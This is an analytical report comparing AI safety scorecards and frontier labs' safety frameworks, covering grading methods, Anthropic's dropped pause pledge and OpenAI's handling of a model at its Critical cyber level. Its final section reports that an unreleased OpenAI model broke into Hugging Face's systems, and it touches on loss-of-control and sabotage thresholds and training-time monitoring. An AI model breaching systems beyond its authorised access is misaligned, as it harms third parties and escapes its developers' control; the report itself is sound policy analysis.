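Only the indicators on system prompts and behaviour specifications are purely about disclosure. The G7 and incident indicators are partly about it, since both can lead to public documents. The other six mostly record what a company has signed, whom it has answered and what its leaders think. Two of those six concern the institute's own survey and its statement on superintelligence.

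The grading scale also mixes disclosure and opinion. To earn an A, a company must make detailed, verifiable disclosures, cooperate fully with outside evaluations and advocate for stronger safety standards, including in legislation. A company that published everything but lobbied against every safety bill could not earn an A under that description.

A company's submissions to lawmakers are worth collecting because they help show whether it means what it says elsewhere. Reviewers criticised Google DeepMind, for example, for the gap between its chief executive's warnings about AI and Google's conduct on policy. But that is a judgement about sincerity, and including it in a grade for information sharing makes the grade hard to interpret.

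Google DeepMind earned a B- although it publishes neither its system prompts nor a detailed behaviour specification, while xAI earned a D despite publishing Grok's system prompts. Google DeepMind's advantage must come largely from the other eight indicators, where it submitted a G7 report, signed the full EU code and completed the survey. DeepSeek scored well above xAI on Stanford's index but slightly below it on this one.

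Reviewers set their own weights, so nobody outside the panel can remove the opinion indicators and recalculate the grades. Those indicators may not have counted for much, since Z.ai got a D even though it answered the survey and its chief executive was the only company leader to endorse the superintelligence statement.

The grading sheets are more useful than the grades for finding out what a company has disclosed. In them, the Future of Life Institute notes, for example, that Anthropic's published prompts cover its website and mobile apps but not the version it sells to software developers. The developer Simon Willison found that the published prompts also leave out descriptions of the tools the model can use. Under incident reporting, the sheets give the same summary of Chinese law for all three Chinese companies. The institute added such summaries so that reviewers wouldn't judge Chinese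 companies by Western habits of voluntary publication, but a legal duty to report incidents doesn't show that a company reports them.

### Changes since December 2025

The table compares the latest scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and with the first edition's scores, which Tom's Guide listed in *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*.

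| Company | First edition, 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change since December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | – | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
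| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | – |

The top three companies' scores hardly changed, and Meta's was the only score to improve. The institute's summary singles out xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh, but DeepSeek lost slightly more points than xAI.

The current grades are easier to compare with December's than with the first edition's, because the institute kept all 35 of the December indicators and added two, on major incidents and military use. Trager also joined the panel, so some small changes may come from a different mix of reviewers. In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic received a D+ for transparency and communication, while xAI and Zhipu each got a C, but at least three of the ten current Information Sharing indicators concern things that did not exist then: the G7 reporting scheme, the EU code and the superintelligence statement.

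Anthropic's total was stable, but its grades changed in all six domains. Risk Assessment fell from B to C+ and Information Sharing from A- to B+, while the other four grades rose by a step. Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B- even though reviewers criticised Anthropic for weakening its promise to pause development. The reviewers also judged its framework the most detailed of the nine companies', so the grade may reflect the document's thoroughness more than the firmness of its commitments.

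### The panel's findings

Companies scored lowest in the Existential Safety domain. Reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which did better than the rest because of their research and support for outside researchers. One reviewer objected to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, because detecting a problem doesn't prevent it.

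In Risk Assessment, the panel found almost no independent review of companies' safety tests. It also found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship model under review. Anthropic had run some on an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so Krishan (2026) overstates the finding in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* by claiming that none of the nine companies runs such trials.

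Reviewers also raised the growing military use of AI. They criticised Anthropic over a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the system had been used. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral have also pursued defence partnerships. Anthropic still got the best grade in Current Harms.

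Some of the harshest findings come from fewer people than the summary implies. In its key findings, the Future of Life Institute says "reviewers" think the weakened pause promises have "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but later in the report the phrase comes from one reviewer, writing about Anthropic. The institute also says in the key findings that "panelists" called the efforts of four companies "entirely inadequate". In the detailed discussion, one reviewer calls Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

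Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) repeats the stronger version, attributing the comment about undermined frameworks to the whole panel. Other reviewers may well agree with it, and several criticised the retreat from pause promises. But because the reviewers' grades are confidential and their comments anonymous, readers can't tell whether the comment reflects a consensus or one reviewer's opinion.

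### What the institute cannot check

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges its main limitation, which is that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. The Risk Assessment domain is meant to cover tests that companies have carried out, not tests they have only promised, but the evidence for most of those tests is the company's own account. The panel would probably reward a company that exaggerated how hard it had tried to bring out a model's dangerous abilities.

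The index may also underrate companies that disclose little. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble distinguishing a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got an F in Risk Assessment because they gave reviewers almost nothing to assess, so it is unclear whether they ran any serious tests. The index also leaves out some important practices. It has no indicator for how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose enough about it.

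The Current Harms grade relies least on companies' own accounts. Outside groups created its four safety benchmarks, and much of the evidence on incidents comes from journalists and courts. The companies rank somewhat differently here than they do overall. Meta, which is fourth overall, gets a D-, below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which each get a C-. Part of the difference may be that a company with a huge consumer business attracts more lawsuits and press attention. One reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over child safety. The institute warns that benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate the harm.

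The grades also exclude evidence that emerged after the cut-off date. Reviewers graded in June, so they could not consider the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters that the company disclosed in August.

### Objections to the panel

Axios objects that an institute known for campaigning against catastrophic AI risk has picked a panel that includes several researchers and advocates with similar concerns. Russell has issued public warnings about AI, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal initiated a well-known 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The grading sheet for Information Sharing lists company leaders' signatures on that statement as evidence that they take extreme risks seriously. The indicators reflect the same view of AI risk as the panel, whether or not Krueger graded that domain.

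The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but it accepts that their backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments". It also publishes the grading sheets, so a sceptic can reach different grades from the same facts.

The objection probably affects the level of the grades more than the order. Averaging the letter grades without Existential Safety and Information Sharing, the domains most exposed to the objection, gives the same ranking, except that Alibaba Cloud moves ahead of Z.ai, which it had trailed by 0.01. A panel less worried about catastrophe might have given Anthropic a B, but it would probably still have ranked Anthropic first and Mistral last. This is only a partial test, because the same seven people graded the other four domains.

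Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights publicly, because customers can then add safety controls to suit their own use. It also argued that open models allow independent scrutiny and prevent a handful of companies from deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

Mistral has a point about some indicators. One covers whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once the weights are public. But a company that releases weights can still publish a whistleblowing policy and a safety framework. Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework and had not done so by June 2026.

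Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, and Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering, cautioned Krishan against reading the ranking as a contest between closed American labs and open models from elsewhere. xAI, an American company with closed models, is near the bottom with DeepSeek. Tegmark declined to speculate on whether the top three do better because they are American or because they are the richest and have been doing this work the longest.

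## Safety frameworks scored against risk management in other industries

The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management and runs its own, much more detailed rating. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. It gives the reasoning for each of the 780 scores, with quotations where available.

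An earlier paper, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), proposed grading the frameworks with seven criteria, 21 indicators and six grades, but did not apply them to any company. SaferAI's criteria are more specific and come from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

### The reasoning behind the criteria

In SaferAI's model, a company first states the most risk it will accept, called its risk tolerance. Ideally, this combines a probability with a severity. One of the study's examples is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

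Nobody can directly measure the chance that a model will cause serious harm before releasing it, so a company needs indicators it can measure. What SaferAI calls key risk indicators are signs of danger, such as the model's score on a hacking test. Key control indicators show how well the safeguards work, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed. The company sets a threshold for each, and if the model reaches the danger threshold, the safeguards must meet theirs.

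Suppose a company adopts the $500 million tolerance. It sets the danger threshold at a model that can break into a well-defended corporate network unaided, and its safeguard standard requires that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed. It then has to work through how an attack would unfold and show that these safeguards would keep the risk from such a model within the tolerance. If the risk is still too high, the company needs a stricter standard. If it can't meet the standard, it pauses development or deployment until it can.

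A company that skips the first step still accepts some level of risk, but outsiders have to infer that level from the safeguards it chooses.

None of the twelve companies completes the chain. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI uses lower figures for misuse, more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and sets no tolerance for loss of control.

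Safety frameworks rarely set measurable danger thresholds. OpenAI has one for AI that improves AI, which is reached if a full generation of progress, like that from its o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and this pace lasts for several months. No company commits to a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum jailbreak rate.

### From a quotation to a score

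The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. A company gets 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. Zero means the framework doesn't mention the subject. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

OpenAI's 53% for transparency, part of the governance dimension, is the average of three scores:

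- **Reporting risks to the public: 75%.** OpenAI promises to "release information about our Preparedness Framework results" for major deployments, including the scope of testing and its reasons for deploying.
- **Explaining who makes decisions: 75%.** OpenAI has a section on governance, which describes its internal Safety Advisory Group and the safety committee of its board.
- **Sharing information with governments and other companies: 10%.** OpenAI mentions working with them but does not specify what it would share. Anthropic and G42 do, and get 90%.

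Transparency makes up 5% of the governance dimension, so these three scores contribute 2.7 percentage points to OpenAI's governance score of 35%. Governance is a quarter of the total, so they account for about 0.7 points of OpenAI's overall 33%. If OpenAI matched Anthropic on information sharing, its overall score would rise by only a third of a point. The criterion on pausing when safeguards fall short has more than twice the weight of all three transparency criteria combined. Under the Stanford index, OpenAI would have earned far more credit for disclosing information, but none for promising to pause.

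One researcher initially scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two others then checked everything for consistency. Stelling and colleagues say they repeated this until disagreements were minimal, but they don't report how often the scorers agreed. Readers can at least look up the passage behind a score and challenge the score, which they can't do with the Future of Life Institute's confidential grades.

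Some subtotals are harder to reproduce than OpenAI's. Cohere scores 10%, 0% and 10% for its danger thresholds, which come to 5.5% with the stated weights, but the published subtotal is 15%. The study uses alternative formulas for some criteria, which might explain the difference. A discrepancy of that size changes an overall score by only about half a point.

### The results

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
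|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
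| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| **Median** | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| **Best of all twelve combined** | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |
| **Gap (points)** | 31 | 22 | 33 | 55 | 36 |

The "best of all twelve" row describes a hypothetical company whose framework combined the highest-scoring passages on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. The study's abstract gives 51%, apparently by mistake. That figure results from using OpenAI's 28% for risk analysis, the highest score of any single company, instead of the combined 39%.

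The gap is widest in governance. Companies could borrow risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors from banks or nuclear operators, and at least one of the twelve has already committed to something similar for most of these. In risk analysis, even the imaginary company scores only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods needed may not exist yet, so copying competitors would help less there.

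On some criteria, almost every company scores poorly. Nine companies score zero on looking for risks nobody has thought of yet, and the other three score 10% or less. They test for familiar dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but have no stated process for finding others before release. Immature methods can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI promised dedicated work on identifying new categories of risk in an earlier version of its framework.

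Meta scores highest on setting a risk tolerance, at 22%. It describes the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud, but no company states both how bad an outcome would be and how likely it may be.

The study's loss-of-control score is based on evidence that a model would be safe even if it were capable of doing harm on its own. The median score is 6%, and the highest is OpenAI's 30%. Anthropic promises to develop an "affirmative case" for safety without saying how it would do so, and Google DeepMind says it is researching approaches. These may be honest answers to an unsolved research problem, but they give outsiders no plan to assess.

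Independent oversight is also weak. Seven companies say nothing about internal audit of AI risk, and only OpenAI and Naver describe a board committee with clear responsibility for that risk. Only Anthropic has a clearly designated executive risk officer, but that officer also approves training and deployment decisions and so may not be able to check them independently. All twelve companies score zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

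### Present or absent: METR's comparison

METR's December 2025 comparison covers the same twelve companies but records only which of nine common elements each framework contains. Six companies' frameworks contain all nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. SaferAI scored those six frameworks between 18% and 34%.

The next table compares two of METR's six elements with the closest SaferAI criteria. The match is approximate because the two groups define some items differently.

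| Element METR found in both | Closest SaferAI criterion | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Describing a danger threshold for every risk | 50% | 25% |
| Security of model weights | Defining security measures precisely | 50% | 25% |
| Deployment safeguards | Defining misuse safeguards precisely | 50% | 50% |
| Conditions for halting deployment and for halting development (two elements) | Pausing if safeguards fall short | 50% | 10% |
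| Full elicitation | Matching the effort of real attackers | 90% | 50% |
| Timing and frequency of tests | Repeating tests at set intervals | 0% | 10% |
| Accountability | All of governance | 35% | 12% |
| Updating the policy | No separate criterion | – | – |

The row on timing shows how a framework can get a tick from METR and a zero from SaferAI. METR's element covers when tests happen as well as how often, so a promise to test before deployment probably counts. SaferAI wants companies to repeat tests both after a fixed period and after a given increase in computing power. Only Anthropic specifies both, and it gets 100%.

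Google DeepMind's framework looks complete on METR's list but weak on SaferAI's, partly because its wording is vague. It refers decisions to an "appropriate governance function" without naming one, and says the company "may" update its safety arguments "if deemed necessary". METR's list also has no element for risk tolerance, where SaferAI gives Google DeepMind 4%, or for finding unknown risks, where it gives 0%.

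The two studies still rank the companies in a broadly similar order. The six frameworks that METR found complete are SaferAI's top six, though Amazon, whose framework lacks one element, ties with Microsoft after rounding. Cohere comes last in both. METR's checklist is a reasonable way to find out which subjects a company has covered, but it doesn't distinguish Anthropic from Microsoft, whose SaferAI scores differ by 16 points.

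### What a low score can mean

SaferAI scores companies on their written commitments, which they can break. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. xAI still gets 75% for committing to report its risks publicly. Scores can also be too low, since a company with careful staff but a short framework will score badly.

SaferAI's researchers read the policies but did not inspect any implementation. The study discloses this, but readers can easily miss it. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported an earlier edition of the ratings as a verdict on practices, and explained a score of 100% as measures "implemented in an exemplary fashion". SaferAI's own scale encourages that reading, because it describes the higher scores by how thorough the implementation appears.

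The criteria also don't measure how good a promised process is. A company could earn credit for a clear capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring an outside auditor who lacked the necessary expertise.

SaferAI gives companies little credit for simply being open about which risks they exclude. Cohere says it leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and AI autonomy, arguing that research on these risks is immature. SaferAI scores Cohere 10% for justifying its exclusions because the company cites no supporting studies. Meta also gets 10%, for listing its conditions for including a risk without explaining why the risks it left out fail to meet them. Cohere's argument may be wrong, but it gives readers a reason they can dispute, and the equal scores don't reflect this difference.

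Equal scores may be fair if the question is whether a company has bound itself to anything. But frameworks also help companies work out their own approach, and for that purpose admitting uncertainty is better than inventing a precise threshold. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit this internal use, and conclude that current frameworks serve it better than they serve outsiders who want to hold companies to account. The distinction has started to matter legally, since California can now fine a company for breaching its own framework.

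Companies can also object that aviation and nuclear power, the industries they are compared with, had decades to develop their methods. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) gives this objection some support. It finds that international risk management standards are more mature and systematic than AI companies' frameworks, but are often abstract, were not designed for frontier AI and change too slowly to keep up with it. Adopting one would therefore not guarantee a good risk analysis.

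But older industries learned much of what they know from accidents, and some AI accidents might be too large or irreversible to learn from. The objection is also much weaker for governance than for risk analysis, since a lab can, for example, appoint an internal auditor without a scientific breakthrough.

The imaginary company's 54% is partial evidence against the complaint about unfair standards, because every passage in its framework comes from a real one. However, a commitment is easier to write than to keep. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the study treats as leading the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company with less capable models may find it easy to promise strict measures that it doesn't expect to need soon.

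SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, which it discloses: it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. G42 has the only dedicated management risk committee among the twelve and the strongest commitment to external audits. The main finding doesn't depend on G42, since leaving it out would lower the imaginary company's score by only about one and a half points, but the conflict is a reason for more caution about G42's own rank.

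Small differences in rank also call for caution. SaferAI scores Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, both rank Google DeepMind higher. Those two ratings also count factors such as safety research and model cards, while SaferAI considers only the framework. Meta's framework is more explicit about how disasters could happen, and Google DeepMind's leaves the company more discretion.

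### How the scores have moved

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, covered research papers and system cards as well as safety frameworks. By July 2025, it was rating only the frameworks. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores had both fallen, and OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind for second place. Some of that change may be due to the narrower scope, since companies no longer got credit for good research unless they also made firm promises.

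Scores hardly changed between the July 2025 ratings and the March 2026 version of the study. Anthropic went from 35% to 34%, Meta from 22% to 21% and xAI from 18% to 16%, while OpenAI stayed at 33% and Google DeepMind at 20%. xAI had rewritten its framework in August 2025, replacing "would" with "may" in several commitments.

None of these scores covers the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in February 2026, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a substantial update. The new version dropped Anthropic's promise to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic had 50% on SaferAI's pause criterion, and a zero there would lower its overall score by about 1.6 points, enough to put it behind OpenAI if nothing else changed. The Future of Life Institute's panel, which used SaferAI's indicators but its own weights, raised Anthropic's frameworks grade after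 the same change.

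## What the frameworks commit labs to, and how the commitments changed

SaferAI's scores summarise how thorough and firm each framework is, but only the individual clauses show what a lab must do about a particular dangerous model. Labs keep rewriting their frameworks, so the requirements also depend on the version. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reached version 3.4 in July 2026, its fifth version that year and apparently still the latest. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1.

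### What the labs track, and who decides

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; misaligned AI and automated AI research |
| Example of a threshold | Models that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" | Models that can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical ..." | A "critical capability level", at which a model without extra safeguards could cause severe harm |
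| What it triggers | Outside review of heavily redacted risk reports; delays, depending on what competitors do | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | A safety case, which needs internal approval before broad deployment |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leaders, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |

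OpenAI's example is a "Critical" threshold, the level above "High". A model at "Critical" poses a new kind of danger, and OpenAI needs safeguards during its development as well as before its release. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking. If Anthropic built a model that met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the model's hacking ability alone would not cross any of Anthropic's thresholds.

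At all three companies, the decision-makers work for the company. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Anthropic's two decision-makers need further approval only if they rely heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the board, must also approve the risk report.

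The entries on Google DeepMind's review process come from *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Version 3.1 of the framework added a governance section, which a newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls "thin". The analysis also criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment.

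### Which promises an outsider could catch a lab breaking

Promises to publish something on schedule are the easiest to check. Outsiders can see whether Anthropic releases its risk reports on time, for example. Anthropic also promises to post each new version of its policy, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. Outsiders could similarly see that xAI's model card for Grok 4 was missing.

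Other promises are specific, but only insiders such as employees and directors could tell firsthand whether the company keeps them. Anthropic commits to sharing each unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees. It also commits to investigating staff reports that it has broken the policy, and to updating the board on those reports every quarter.

Companies sometimes report their own lapses. In October 2024, Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short of its first policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps before answering. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

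Outsiders may not be able to find out who carries out a lab's framework. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed in public. Outsiders can't tell if the analysis is late, because they don't know when Anthropic made that determination.

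Some clauses leave so much to the company's discretion that it could hardly break them. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations its other commitments don't cover. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a dangerous model. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it had strengthened the requirements for what this means in practice. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of the new text still found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse.

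### Anthropic gives up its pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that crossed a capability threshold needed the next level of protection, whatever other companies were doing.

The detailed terms of the pledge were somewhat softer. If a model needed the third level of safeguards and Anthropic couldn't provide them immediately, version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to "reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" by other means until it could. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, an early critic argued that the company's presentation was misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause, and said they didn't expect Anthropic to pause in practice.

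Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The stricter measures for more dangerous models are mostly recommendations to the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research:

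- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

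Anthropic has not promised to delay if a rival is close behind and careless. It has also not promised to delay models below the threshold, though it remains free to pause. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgment.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting its safety framework: the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, the US government had become less interested in regulating AI, and a single company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels alone.

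Anthropic gives biology as an example of ambiguity. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time it ended.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to use thresholds to persuade governments or rival companies. It is a weaker reason for giving up a pause pledge, since a company can pause when it is unsure. Anthropic says that in the ambiguous cases so far, it was cautious and added the safeguards.

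Anthropic's case is mostly about competition. It argues that if careful companies pause and others don't, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace. To show how demanding the highest levels could be, it cites a RAND report that calls SL5, a standard for protecting models from the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". The example somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the new policy recommends that the industry meet roughly SL4, one level lower.

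One can object that a safety promise is most useful when competition makes it hard to keep, which is when this one now lapses. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It presented the change as the honest alternative to defining the higher safety levels in a way that made them easy to meet. A company that expects to break a promise does better to withdraw it openly beforehand, but people who had relied on this one still lost something.

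People also disagree about what the original idea was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change, says that the plan never depended on "commitments being ironclad". It argues that voluntary policies could be a floor for regulation if politicians became serious about AI risk, and might be the best available option if they didn't. Commenters on the post cited an earlier description of these policies, which said that companies would delay development "if needed" to have safeguards ready in time. One commenter accepted that this doesn't explicitly promise that a company would pause alone, but thought it would be odd to read it as "unless other groups are not also delaying".

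### A higher threshold for automated research

The threshold for automated research also changed, though the change received less attention than the pause pledge. Version 2.1 had two levels. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the lower level, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later. The current threshold, which resembles the old higher level, is met if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the overall rate of progress. A separate threshold, for AI systems that could plausibly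 carry out serious sabotage, covers some of the concerns behind the lower level.

In version 3.4, Anthropic also specified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace constant. It reasons that the slowdown might well continue to offset the acceleration. That could be right, but under this rule a model could do a very large share of the research without counting as "highly capable".

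Anthropic's delay commitments and its firm requirement for outside review of risk reports apply only above this threshold. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it.

### What Anthropic offered instead

Version 3.0 added the risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists dated goals. Anthropic publicly grades its progress on these goals but says they are not "hard commitments".

One goal Anthropic set in February 2026 was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it completed the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties it had run against its biological weapons filters between April and September. Anthropic set the test, ran it and judged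 the result, so outsiders can't easily tell how good the system is.

The rewritten policy explains more of the company's reasoning but makes fewer binding promises. For most models, this is probably a good trade for outsiders, because the old promises were hard to check. It is a worse trade for the most dangerous models, because an employee or board member could have cited the old pledge to argue for a pause.

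### Similar changes at other labs

OpenAI had made a similar exception ten months before Anthropic. The marginal risk section of its April 2025 framework allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI therefore kept more of its promise than Anthropic did, although it also decides for itself whether it has met these conditions.

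Google DeepMind similarly acknowledges, according to ConductAtlas, that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them. Its recent revisions have mostly added detail. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed its critical levels to the threats that need the strictest governance, and said it would continue to apply safeguards before a model reached those levels. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* is positive about these and a stricter security standard, but notes that Google DeepMind published this version without a press release, unlike the earlier ones. The company announced the new levels in an addition to its September 2025 post. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes a marked-up comparison alongside most new versions.

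xAI's switch from "would" to "may" was a simpler change, but it can turn a promise that someone could break into one that nobody could. Meta's focus on the disasters it wants to prevent leaves room for discretion too, because someone still has to judge whether a given model could bring one about.

### From text to conduct: OpenAI's Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its Critical level. A critic of the April 2025 framework thought the Critical threshold for cybersecurity sounded "extremely high". By December 2025, OpenAI was preparing for each new model to reach its High level. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's models' score on a hacking exercise rose from 27% to 76% between August and November that year.

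On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" that the unreleased Astra had reached Critical. It had concluded this the night before, based on internal tests and expert assessments.

Eleven days later OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes "preliminary evidence" about Astra and plans for stronger monitoring and containment throughout training. By then OpenAI had also determined that another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). According to Constantin's *OpenAI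 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. OpenAI also said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI restarted the paused run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

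The framework doesn't forbid OpenAI to release a model at the Critical level, which Axios had described in December as the level at which models are unsafe. The framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, both during development and after release. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so it promised to "halt further development" until it had.

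OpenAI therefore had to write the standard for its own model while preparing to release it. The halt clause is weaker than it sounds because the company could end the halt by specifying safeguards it considered good enough. OpenAI may well have chosen demanding safeguards, but the framework does not require anyone outside the company to agree that they are sufficient.

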